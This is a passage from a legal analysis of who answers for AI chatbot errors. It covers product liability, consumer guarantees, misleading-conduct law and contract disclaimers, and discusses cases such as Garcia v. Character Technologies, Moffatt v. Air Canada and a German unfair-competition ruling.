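Even where the guarantees apply, a free user has less to gain from them. Price is relevant to acceptable quality, so she can expect less than someone who pays $30 a month, and she has no payment to be refunded. Her useful claim is for the loss that a bad answer caused. The EU leaves these damages largely to national law, but it allows a consumer who provided data instead of money to end the contract over even a minor fault, which a consumer who paid money cannot do.

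### Books and compasses in American law

American courts have mostly asked whether words can be a product. In the Ninth Circuit case *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book.

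The appeals court distinguished the physical book, which may be a product, from the ideas in it, which are not. It did so mainly because product liability law developed for tangible things such as tires and insecticides, and because liability without fault could frighten people out of sharing ideas. The readers proposed a narrower rule for books that teach dangerous activities, but the judges saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise and one on how to live well. They also held that a publisher has no duty to check its books for accuracy, so the negligence claim failed.

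The readers' best argument was that courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products. The judges compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly, and the encyclopedia to a book on how to use a compass. They suggested that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be like the compass. A footnote adds that a compass can be defective if it explodes or if it leads its owner over a cliff.

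A chatbot fits both halves of that comparison. Its output is prose, like the encyclopedia's, but the user has asked for a result and the software has produced the wrong one. An AI tool that identifies mushrooms from photographs looks more like a compass, and an assistant that writes an essay on mushroom hunting more like the book. *Winter* is also less helpful to an AI provider than to a publisher, because Putnam sold somebody else's words, while the provider's own system composes the answer.

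The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) considered this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. She sued the company and Google for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices, among other claims. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case and argued that the app was a service.

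On 21 May 2025 the court let most of the claims continue. It accepted that ideas and expressions are generally not products, as in *Winter*, but distinguished them from the design of the app that delivers them. It relied partly on a Florida case where a trial court treated the Lyft app as a product because the plaintiff alleged that its design had distracted a driver. Garcia complained about what the characters had said, but also that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The court held that the app was a product so far as her claims arose from these defects in the app. It also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of the underlying model, a component of the app.

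The distinction is clear for age checks, which a company can add without changing the chatbot's output, but much less clear for the model itself. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, that reasoning could cover almost any bad answer, because a different design would have produced a different answer. The mushroom encyclopedia's errors were also possible only because nobody had checked the text, and the publisher still won. A later court will probably need a narrower test, such as whether the plaintiff can identify a safeguard that would have worked regardless of the ideas or opinions the chatbot expressed.

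### The free-speech defence

The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred every claim because Character.AI's users have a right to receive speech. The court allowed the company to assert that right for its users, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who could not buy its beer.

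The company then had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. The court said the resemblance was not enough. Games are protected because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and characters, and the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same.

The court drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 case about social media. She reasoned that an algorithm a company writes to remove posts supporting a particular view carries out a human choice, but that it is less obvious that any person has chosen a message when the company has an AI tool remove whatever the tool classifies as hateful. The court found Character.AI's output closer to the second example and was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

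The free-speech advocacy group FIRE calls that analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some force, because if the right belongs to the people who read the output, the absence of a human author should matter less. In *The Mutations of Machine Speech*, Figueroa (2026) cites the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones for a similar point, that courts ask whether there is speech rather than whether there is a speaker. He also discusses *Search King v. Google* (2003), in which a federal court in Oklahoma treated Google's ranking of websites as a protected opinion. European law instead regulated search results as a use of personal data.

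*Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, an article from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that chatbot output deserves First Amendment protection. According to the article, this protection would likely defeat most injury claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. The defence would be far less useful to a shop whose chatbot misstates its refund policy, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

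No appeals court reviewed the *Garcia* ruling. The trial judge refused to certify an immediate appeal in July 2025, as the National Law Review notes, and the case settled before trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the lawsuit in January 2026 and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026).

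The ruling is an early decision by one trial court, which had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other judges need not follow it. Families have since brought similar suits, and AI companies still contest the "product" label. In May 2026 Google asked a California court to dismiss one of these suits, arguing that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots do not suit product liability, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

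### How many mistakes the guarantees allow

After a court classifies an AI feature as a good, a service or a product, it still has to decide how good the feature must be. No guarantee requires perfection or specifies an acceptable error rate.

A woman might tell a software company that she needs an assistant to read her household bills and put the due dates in her calendar, and the company might say that its $20-a-month assistant will do that. If she sends it 25 bills a month and it gets 2% of the dates wrong, it makes six mistakes a year on average, with about a 40% chance of at least one in any month. If each mistake leads to a $15 late fee, she pays an average of $90 a year in late fees on top of the $240 subscription.

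The company would point out that the assistant is right 98% of the time. Her best reply is that she can't tell which 2% is wrong, so to find six bad dates she would have to check all 300 bills, which is the work she was paying to avoid. That arguably makes the assistant unfit for the purpose she stated. If she had wanted help drafting messages to her landlord, the same error rate would hardly matter, because she would read each draft before sending it. A court might therefore do better to ask how easily the user can catch a mistake than to look for a single acceptable error rate.

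Acceptable quality also depends on the price and on what the company told her. *Fitness for purpose in a different sense* (Atfield, Corsaro and Judge, 2025) advises businesses to consider price, warnings, product testing and industry practice when deciding how to show that an AI product meets Australian standards. Misreading one date in 50 looks poor if rival assistants misread one in 500. If they all misread one in 30, the company is in a stronger position, although a reasonable consumer might still find all of them unacceptable for paying bills.

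Due care depends instead on what the company could have done to prevent the mistakes. Suppose it could have a second model reread every bill, at one cent per bill, and catch five of the six mistakes. The check would cost $3 a year and save the customer $75 in fees. A company that knew this and skipped the check would have trouble showing due care. If no known method reduced the errors, the company would probably have met the due care guarantee, and the customer would have to rely on fitness for purpose.

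It also matters whether the court examines one answer or the whole system. Under the law of goods, the consumer acquired the assistant, so a single wrong date is only evidence about its quality. Under the law of services, she could describe each bill as a separate job, like one visit from a cleaner. But the company exercises care when it builds, tests and monitors the system, and nobody there handles her individual electricity bill. On either approach, one mistake would rarely prove carelessness.

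Proving the error rate may be difficult too. Suppose the company advertises 99% accuracy and, after a year, the woman has found six mistakes in 300 bills, twice as many as the advertisement implies. If mistakes occur independently, an assistant that was 99% accurate would still make six or more in about 8% of such years. Her records therefore suggest that the claim is false but don't prove it. The company could easily settle the question by measuring the rate across all its customers. The Digital Content Directive addresses this imbalance by requiring the trader to prove that a subscription conformed to the contract if a fault appears while the subscription is running. Australia and New Zealand have no such rule for consumers.

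### Remedies when the fault is in the model

Repair, replacement and resupply are easy to picture for a ripped pair of shorts, but whether they would fix the bill assistant depends on why it makes mistakes. Some errors are systematic. If the assistant reads 3/4 as 4 March when the bill means 3 April, it will misread every date written that way. Other errors are closer to random, and the assistant may read the same bill correctly on a second attempt.

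To repair the system, the company could correct the date problem with a line of instructions, or add the second check for errors that seem random. Because customers share a hosted model, a repair made for one customer usually affects all of them, and it may make the assistant worse at something else. The company should also have to show that the repair worked. A test on several thousand bills would show whether the error rate had fallen, while one correct answer would be little evidence.

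Replacing a product does not remedy a fault in its AI model unless the replacement uses a different model or model version. If an AI fridge misidentifies food because its camera is broken, a new fridge would fix the problem, but if the model is at fault, an identical fridge will make the same mistakes.

Resupplying a service means performing it again. That could correct most of the random errors, since each of the six misread bills would have a 98% chance of being read correctly the second time. But it would repeat every systematic error, and it would come too late for a bill that is already overdue.

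In Australia, the company can choose among these remedies only if the failure is minor. The failure is major if the assistant is unfit for the stated purpose and the company can't easily fix it within a reasonable time. The woman can then cancel and claim a refund, less a reasonable amount for work already done. Several minor failures can also add up to a major one if a reasonable consumer who knew about them all wouldn't have bought the product. That rule could apply to a product that makes several small mistakes, but only if the court treats each mistake as a failure to meet a guarantee. She can also claim the late fees, and her case for them is fairly strong because she told the company why the dates mattered.

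If the company refuses to fix the problem, or fails to within a reasonable time, consumers in Australia and New Zealand can also have it fixed elsewhere and recover the reasonable cost. The woman cannot hire someone to repair a model on the provider's servers, but she might pay a different service to redo the bills and send the company the invoice.

Under the Digital Content Directive, she would normally have to let the company bring the assistant into conformity first. If the company failed to do so, or if the repair was impossible or disproportionately expensive, she could ask for a lower price or end the contract. A lower price suits an unreliable assistant fairly well because she could keep using it. If having to check dates made it worth a quarter less to her, she could pay $15 a month instead of $20.

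## Who answers when a chatbot misleads a customer

A customer who acts on a chatbot's false answer usually wants to sue over the statement, not the quality of the chatbot. To win, she has to show that the statement is attributable to a business. The courts that have considered this found attribution easy to establish when the chatbot was on a company's own website and described that company. It is much harder to establish when a general assistant misinforms its user about something other than the company that provides it.

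### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved relatives, and its chatbot told Moffatt that people could claim them after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket date. The answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out claims after travel.

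Moffatt bought full-price flights in both directions and applied for the discount on 17 November. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why, and the argument is odd because companies routinely answer for what their staff tell customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers paraphrased it as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

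Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground, so Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss. Rivers found Air Canada careless because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline also did not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other.

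The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (Two slips in the arithmetic cost Moffatt C$20, because the figures for the two flights actually give C$670.88.)

The ruling is weaker authority than its fame suggests. In an email to a list of legal scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so a better-prepared airline might have had a defence. Air Canada also gave no information about how its chatbot worked. Although this is the most cited case on AI hallucination, the wrong answer may have been fixed text that someone at the airline had written, not a hallucination. The conversation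 took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Under negligence law, a company may also avoid liability if it tested its chatbot thoroughly but the chatbot still misled a customer. In New Zealand or Australia, Moffatt could have relied on the general ban on misleading conduct, and the claim for the fare would not have depended on how careful the airline had been.

### A German ruling under unfair-competition law

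The Higher Regional Court of Hamm dealt with a case much closer to a true hallucination on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments whose managing directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick und Dr. Nick". Both men are doctors, but neither has completed accredited specialist training. In April 2025 the company's chatbot described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Asked again, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and then in aesthetic treatments, two titles that do not exist in Germany. Each answer ended by offering an appointment.

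Aesthetify said that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decided what it answered. Nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, bad training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. An outside firm had built the chatbot using only Aesthetify's own texts, which contained no false claims about the two directors, so Aesthetify saw no reason to expect this mistake.

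The court rejected these arguments. German unfair-competition law applies to a "commercial act", which includes what a business does by technical means. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice had treated a contract generated by software as the act of the company behind the software, although no person drafted each one. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the earlier program assembled passages written by people, while the chatbot perhaps did not. They thought this made no difference, because in both cases a business had decided to use a system that answered each request without human involvement. They also treated the outside firm's decisions about the chatbot as made on Aesthetify's behalf.

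After the complaint, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off. It then added an instruction to answer questions about specialists neutrally, and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court took the ease of this repair as proof that the company had enough control. That reasoning is persuasive for errors already found, but less so for a company's ability to prevent errors nobody has noticed, since no filter can list every false sentence in advance.

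The difference mattered little here because the association wanted an injunction, not damages, so it did not have to find a patient who had booked an appointment because of the answers. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop describing the doctors as specialists and to pay €260 in warning costs. Each culpable breach of the order carries a fine of up to €250,000. Because the breach must be culpable, a company that did everything it reasonably could to prevent one might avoid the fine if its chatbot repeated the claim.

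The ruling was not final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standard as static content. That prediction seems fair when a chatbot describes the business that uses it. Air Canada could check its fare policy and Aesthetify knew its directors' qualifications, so both were far better placed than their customers to spot the mistake.

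### Whether a New Zealand shop "engages in" its chatbot's conduct

Pratley worries that nobody would be responsible for the shop's chatbot, partly because the Fair Trading Act (FTA) requires a "person" to have misled the consumer, and a chatbot is not a person. The Commerce Commission takes the opposite view to Pratley in its guidance, but neither opinion binds a court, so the text of the Act matters more.

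Section 45 of the FTA, in the text published by the Parliamentary Counsel Office, gives her worry some support. The section treats conduct by a company's director, servant or agent as the company's own if that person acted within their actual or apparent authority. The same applies to anyone else who acts on the company's behalf with the consent of such a person. Each rule is written for an intermediary that is a human being or a company. A chatbot has no legal personality, so it does not fall within the section just because people call it the shop's "agent".

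Section 45 adds to a company's liability, and nothing in its wording makes it the only basis for that liability. It provides that the company has "also" engaged in what its agent did. If a shop prints the wrong price in a catalogue, the shop has published that price, and nobody asks whether the catalogue was an agent. Likewise, a shop that puts a chatbot on its website and invites questions about refunds has published the chatbot's answers, even though it has not read them.

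A human employee chose the chatbot, connected it to the website and decided which questions it could answer. Section 45 attributes that employee's conduct to the shop, and under section 2(2) "conduct" includes omissions, such as not testing the refund answers. On this reading, the misleading conduct is giving customers an unreliable source of advice, and no new statutory definition of personhood is needed.

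This argument works best under section 9, the general ban, which covers "conduct". Section 13(i) requires someone to "make" a false or misleading representation about consumer rights, and a shop could say that it never made the statement about the ripped shorts because nobody there composed it. The customer has the better argument, that the statement appeared under the shop's name in answer to a question she had put to the shop, but a careful lawyer would plead both sections.

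Pratley suggests that Parliament could provide a clear way to attribute fault to businesses that fail to take reasonable care over their AI systems. That would remove the doubt about personhood, but it could leave customers worse off. If section 9 already covers the shop's chatbot, customers do not need to prove carelessness now, and a reasonable-care rule might require them to.

### Which claims the due-diligence defences cover

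The shop's argument about control falls under the defences in section 44, which apply in prosecutions. Breaching section 9 is not an offence, so neither the reasonable-mistake defence nor the due-diligence defence applies.

| Proceeding over the chatbot's refund answer | Section 9: misleading conduct | Section 13(i): false statement about consumer rights |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's claim for her loss | Possible, without either defence | Possible, without either defence |
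| Injunction, which anyone may seek | Possible, without either defence | Possible, without either defence |
| Criminal prosecution | Not possible | Possible, with both defences |

If the Commission prosecuted the shop under section 13(i), the shop might plead a reasonable mistake. The New Zealand Law Society told Parliament in July 2026 that this defence is generally accepted to cover mistakes of fact but not of law. The defence would therefore fail if the manager thought ripped shorts carried no right to a remedy. If the manager knew the law but wrongly believed that the chatbot would state it correctly, that is arguably a mistake of fact, and the court would then ask whether the belief was reasonable. Records of several hundred test questions would help show that it was, though a sales brochure probably wouldn't.

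The shop could instead blame "another person", or a cause beyond its control, if it also took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The chatbot does not qualify as another person, and section 44(2) excludes the shop's directors, servants and agents. An independent provider might qualify, but the shop would have to name it to the prosecutor at least seven days before the hearing or get the court's permission. The shop's defence would be strongest if the provider had replaced the model overnight, without notice, after the shop had tested the old one. A shop that installed the chatbot and never checked it afterwards would struggle to show any diligence.

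The customer could also try to sue the provider. Section 43 covers anyone who aided a breach or was "knowingly concerned" in it, so a provider that ignored the shop's reports of false refund answers would be at some risk. A claim on that ground would be weak against a provider that had never heard of the problem.

The Fair Trading Amendment Bill would change this by moving section 13, among other provisions, to civil liability, according to MBIE's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026). The Law Society noted that the bill as introduced has general defences for civil breaches but omits reasonable mistake. It also found section 9 missing from the list of civil provisions, apparently by accident, and warned that injunctions and compensation might then be unavailable for breaches of it. Losing those remedies would remove the customer's simplest claim over a chatbot. It is also unclear whether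 the new civil defences would defeat a customer's claim for compensation as well as a penalty. If they did, the customer could bear a loss that a careful shop has to cover under the present Act. The revised version now before Parliament may differ on these points.

BusinessNZ, a lobby group for employers, told the New Zealand Parliament that errors by automated systems are unavoidable at scale, and that heavy penalties for them would discourage businesses from adopting tools such as AI. It asked Parliament to extend the reasonable-mistake defence to civil cases. It also proposed a safe harbour, or much lower penalties, for a company's first inadvertent system error if the company promptly fixes it and compensates customers.

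The compensation condition makes this less of a threat to customers than a general due-diligence defence would be. However, a chatbot's "first" error can reach thousands of people before anyone notices it. The recommendation also does not require the company to have tested the system beforehand, so a shop could save money on testing and rely on a quick apology. A safe harbour limited to companies that could show both proper testing and prompt repayment would answer most of BusinessNZ's complaint without rewarding companies that skip testing.

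### What the Trivago case established in Australia

In *ACCC v Trivago*, the Federal Court of Australia found in 2020 that the hotel comparison site had misled consumers, and the Full Court dismissed Trivago's appeal later that year. Trivago had advertised itself as a quick and easy way to find the cheapest rate for a hotel. Its website highlighted one offer for each hotel, chosen by an algorithm that gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click. In about two-thirds of listings, the highlighted offer was not the cheapest. In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in penalties.

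Trivago was liable even though no employee picked the misleading offer for any particular hotel. The court considered what an ordinary consumer would understand from the advertisements and website together, and found that the algorithm's results did not match. The same reasoning would clearly apply to a hotel chatbot that recommends a "best deal" based on its commission.

People at Trivago wrote the claim about cheap rates, and the algorithm did roughly what its designers intended. When a chatbot hallucinates a room price, however, no person wrote the false claim, and the system has failed at its task. The Trivago case therefore shows that automation does not excuse a company whose own promises are false, but it leaves open whether the company is the author of every sentence its software generates.

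Section 139B of Australia's Competition and Consumer Act attributes the conduct of directors, employees and agents to a company. Like New Zealand's statute, it is worded as if an agent is a person. A customer can again reply that the business engaged in conduct by running the chatbot.

The Australian defences of reasonable mistake and due diligence also apply only to criminal prosecutions. A breach of section 18, the general ban on misleading conduct, is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, although a customer can claim damages for it. The ACCC can seek civil penalties under section 29 for specific kinds of false statement, such as those about price or consumer rights, without proving intent. The shop's testing would then affect the size of the penalty more than whether the shop is found liable.

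### Misleading by leaving something out

A chatbot can mislead customers by leaving something out, even if everything it says is true. Silence can breach section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law when the circumstances lead a person to reasonably expect that the business would mention a fact if it existed. The appliance shop's chatbot in the Australian Treasury's example therefore need not mention a rival's lower price unless the shop has led customers to expect a comparison across shops.

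Suppose instead that a customer asks the chatbot for a quiet fridge under $1,500, and it recommends one at $1,400. The shop also sells an equally quiet fridge for $1,100, but has set the chatbot to recommend the models with the highest profit margin. The customer's claim is stronger than in the Treasury's example, because the shop knows about the cheaper model and she asked for help choosing from its range. Even so, a salesperson doesn't have to start with the cheapest fridge. The customer's claim would be much stronger if she had asked for the cheapest model that met her needs, or if the chatbot had presented its advice as impartial.

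Accidental omissions are harder to challenge under the Australian Consumer Law, which counts a failure to act as conduct only if it was "otherwise than inadvertently". When a chatbot leaves an important condition out of its answer, nobody intended the omission. New Zealand's definition covers "omitting to do an act" without this exception. An Australian customer can often avoid the problem by relying on what the chatbot did say. If it tells her that she can return a fridge within 30 days but not that this applies only to unopened boxes, she can complain that the statement it made was misleading.

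### A general assistant that misinforms its own user

In all these cases a business misdescribed itself, its terms or the things it sold. Suppose the woman with the ripped shorts instead asks a general AI assistant she subscribes to, not the shop's chatbot, whether she is entitled to a refund. She is, but the assistant's answer is no, so she throws the shorts away and buys another pair for $60. The shop has told her nothing, so she would have to claim against the assistant's provider.

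The provider could first deny that the answer was conduct "in trade", but that argument looks weak. The provider sells answers, and the FTA defines trade broadly enough to include any business activity relating to the supply of services. Section 13(i) might be harder for her to use, since the provider was supplying an assistant and not the shorts whose remedies it misstated, but section 9 does not raise that problem.

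In New Zealand, the news media exemption also gives the customer some help. Section 15 of the FTA exempts newspapers and broadcasters from the misleading-conduct rules for most material other than advertising and matter promoting their own goods or services. Parliament evidently thought that a business publishing false information could otherwise breach the Act, and an AI assistant does not fit easily into either exempt group. Australia's exemption, in section 19 of its consumer law, could be a bigger obstacle because it extends to anyone who carries on "a business of providing information". An AI company might argue that it runs such a business. The customer would answer that Australia's Parliament wrote the exemption to protect journalism and public debate, rather than a paid service that gives one person advice about her purchase.

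The provider's most serious argument is that it only passes on what other people have written. In *Google v ACCC* (2013), the High Court of Australia considered "sponsored links", the advertisements then shown beside Google's search results. Someone who searched for the travel agency Harvey World Travel could see a link that had that name as its headline but led to the website of a competitor, STA Travel. The ACCC argued that Google and the advertiser were both responsible for the misleading advertisement.

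The Full Federal Court agreed with the ACCC because Google's technology had produced the display in response to the user's query. All five High Court judges disagreed. The advertiser had chosen the headline, the keywords and the web address, and Google had not created the link "in any authorial sense", even though its software had assembled the page automatically. Ordinary users would have understood that the message came from an advertiser and that Google was passing it on without endorsing it, much as a newspaper does with the advertisements it prints.

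An AI provider can say that its model also responds automatically to queries using other people's material. But in Google's case, an identifiable advertiser had written the false message, and the ACCC or a misled customer could pursue that advertiser. Nobody outside the AI company wrote the sentence about the shorts, and the web pages in the training data may all have stated the law correctly. If the provider is not the author, the sentence has no author, and a business cannot easily be said to pass on a statement that nobody else made.

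Users also form a different impression. The High Court relied on labels and web addresses that showed people whose advertisement they were reading. A general assistant normally gives one fluent answer under the provider's own brand, and people pay for it because they want an answer rather than a list of what others have said.

A German court has rejected a similar defence for AI search summaries. Two related publishing companies complained that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had confused them with unrelated firms and linked them to scams and subscription traps. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held that the summaries were Google's own content and that Google could not use the legal protections for hosts and search engines. It granted most of the interim injunction the publishers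 sought, even though the summaries linked to their sources. The case concerned the publishers' reputation, not a misled consumer, so it supports the customer's argument about authorship but does not give her a claim.

The comparison with *Google v ACCC* is still somewhat persuasive when an assistant accurately quotes a named website and links to it, because a reasonable user could take that as a report of the website's content. It is much harder to describe an answer that way when it blends five sources into a new conclusion. If an answer cites a source for something the source does not contain, the mistake is the system's own.

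Even if the answer is the provider's own statement, a court would have to decide whether it conveyed a plain assertion that the shop owes no refund or something closer to an opinion. In Australian law, an opinion is not misleading merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it may imply that the speaker has some basis for it. A human adviser's basis is her research or experience. For an assistant, a court might look at whether the provider had tested it on questions about consumer rights, or whether the assistant had checked the statute before answering. The provider would also point to its warnings about mistakes and to the FTC's view that hallucination is not in itself deceptive.

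Finally, the woman would have to prove that the answer caused her loss. The assistant's mistake did not remove her rights against the shop, so if she still had the shorts, she could claim a refund once she learned the truth. She has a real loss because she threw them away, but the provider could argue that a sensible person would have asked the shop first. That argument failed for Air Canada because the chatbot and the correct information were on the same company's website. It is stronger for a provider that has no connection with the shop and no special knowledge of what the shop would do.

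## How much legal weight disclaimers carry

If the woman who threw away her ripped shorts sued the provider of her AI assistant, the provider would point to two disclaimers. A line under the chat window told her that the assistant could be wrong, and the terms of use promised nothing about accuracy. A disclaimer can try to do three things:

- *Correct a false impression.* A warning may stop people from believing a wrong answer, so that nobody is misled. Whether it does depends on what they saw and understood.
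- *Exclude a statutory right.* A clause may say that the company gives no guarantees and accepts no liability. In New Zealand, Australia and the EU, such clauses mostly have no effect against consumers.
- *Lower the expected standard.* A company may describe its product as experimental or unreliable so that customers can expect less of it. This can work for a specific weakness that the company points out before the sale, but it rarely works for safety.

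### What the terms of six AI services say

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat from an EU customer's position. They archived the terms on 6 November 2025 and read 21 documents, mostly leaving out those that the companies did not treat as part of the contract.

The researchers wrote a codebook of 59 questions, such as whether the terms gave any figure for accuracy and who was liable for an output that broke the rules. Two people from a team of four separately coded each service. The pairs disagreed on 86 of about 350 answers, or roughly one in four. In 57 of these cases only one person recorded an answer, and in the other 29 they recorded different answers. A team member with experience of legal terms then resolved each disagreement with the pair. This rate of disagreement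 suggests that an ordinary customer would have little chance of understanding these contracts.

The six companies gave free and paying customers the same terms. None described the specific features a customer was paying for, gave a measure of quality or promised accuracy. All reserved the right to change the service without notice. All made users liable for the outputs they received as well as for what they typed, and none accepted liability for outputs.

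According to the paper's abstract, all six companies disclaimed any assurance of quality, but the detailed findings are more mixed. Every company except Google included a clause supplying the service "as is". Four of those five limited the clause to what the law allows. DeepSeek did not, and it also said that only Chinese law applied. No company explained how much of its disclaimer would survive in the customer's own country. The link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page, and the researchers found the terms through a web search.

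The study shows what companies write, but a court may not enforce it. Legislation may make a provider liable for outputs even if the provider disclaims that liability. Pandit and colleagues are suitably cautious in calling several clauses "potentially unfair", because they did not examine national laws or test any clause in court. They also left out advertisements and on-screen warnings, which matter a great deal in misleading conduct cases.

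The researchers argue that either AI services cannot reach a good standard or their providers are using disclaimers to avoid responsibility. A more ordinary explanation is that software companies have used clauses like these for decades. The researchers also think such disclaimers are probably widespread. They did not compare AI services with other software, so they can't show that AI companies disclaim more than other software companies do.

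### Statutes that override the contract

New Zealand's Fair Trading Act (FTA) and Consumer Guarantees Act (CGA) override any conflicting term in a consumer's contract. A supplier who tries to contract out of the CGA with a consumer commits an offence, because the CGA treats the attempt as a false statement about consumer rights under section 13(i) of the FTA. An AI company that tells New Zealand consumers it excludes all guarantees therefore gains no protection and risks prosecution.

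Both Acts make an exception for deals between businesses. A provider and a shop can agree in writing that the FTA's main rules on misleading conduct will not apply between them, if that is fair and reasonable. A court considers the value of the deal, the parties' bargaining power and whether they had legal advice. A small shop that accepted a large provider's standard terms online could argue that the exclusion was unfair, but a court would have to decide. The shop's customers could still sue it, because they were not parties to the agreement.

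In Australia, section 64 of the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) makes a contract term void if it excludes, restricts or modifies a consumer guarantee. Section 150 does the same for terms that limit claims over safety defects. The ACL has no equivalent section for misleading conduct, but courts have generally reached the same result. In *Henjo Investments v Collins Marrickville* (1988), the seller of a restaurant could not use a clause in the sale contract to escape liability for misleading the buyer.

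A void clause can still mislead customers, who may never ask for a refund if they read that they have no right to one. The ACL separately prohibits false statements about whether a guarantee exists or a contract excludes it. Valve had this problem with its no-refund terms. Adding "to the extent permitted by law" makes a clause harder to call false, but customers must still work out what the law permits.

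Unfair contract terms law can apply to clauses that no specific ban covers, such as one that lets a provider replace the model whenever it likes. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues match the six companies' contracts to three items on the directive's list of terms that may be unfair: limiting the consumer's rights when a service performs badly, changing the service without a valid reason, and letting the company alone decide whether the service meets the contract.

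An unfair term does not bind a European consumer, and the court must raise the issue itself if it has the necessary facts. That helps someone who sues without a lawyer. In New Zealand, only the Commerce Commission can ask a court to declare a term unfair.

A provider's best defence is that "outputs may be inaccurate" describes what it sells. In all three systems, a court generally cannot review the fairness of a term that defines the main subject of the contract, although in the EU that term must be in plain language. This argument seems right for a statement that the assistant makes mistakes, but it doesn't extend to a term that excludes the provider's liability for them.

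### Lowering the standard a consumer may expect

In Australia and New Zealand, a defect that the seller specifically pointed out before the sale doesn't breach the guarantee of quality. If a shop sells shorts with a tag reading "torn seam, half price", the buyer can't later complain about the tear. "AI can make mistakes" is much vaguer. A notice that an app misreads dates written with the day first would be closer to the tag, because the customer could decide whether that weakness mattered to her.

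The torn-seam rule does not apply to services, but a provider could argue that its warning made it unreasonable for the customer to rely on the provider's skill, which would defeat the guarantee of fitness for purpose. That argument would be weak against the woman who said she needed an assistant to read her bills and was told by the company that it would, because a specific assurance to one customer should count for more than a general warning shown to everybody.

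The EU's Digital Content Directive is stricter. Digital content may fall below the directive's objective standard only if the trader tells the consumer specifically which characteristic does so, and she expressly and separately accepts this when she makes the contract. Neither a clause in a long set of terms nor a line under the chat window is enough, because she doesn't accept the clause separately and never accepts the line.

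To meet this requirement, a provider could show an unticked box with the words "This assistant gets about one date in 50 wrong". If the real rate turned out to be one in 20, the customer would have a figure to hold the provider to. None of the six companies in *Terms of (Ab)Use* gave such a figure.

Providers might still lower the standard indirectly. If every company warns of mistakes for long enough, people may come to expect mistakes without ever ticking a box to accept them. The directive does not settle whether that would change what consumers can reasonably expect.

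Disclaimers carry the least legal weight on questions of safety. A recital to the EU's new Product Liability Directive (PLD) states that warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A court can consider warnings when it decides how much safety the public may expect, but a company cannot change that standard by contract.

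### Warranty disclaimers in the United States

American law gives sellers much more freedom. In most states, a seller can exclude the implied warranty of ordinary quality by selling goods "as is" or by including a conspicuous clause that mentions merchantability. Software companies often write this clause in capital letters so that it counts as conspicuous.

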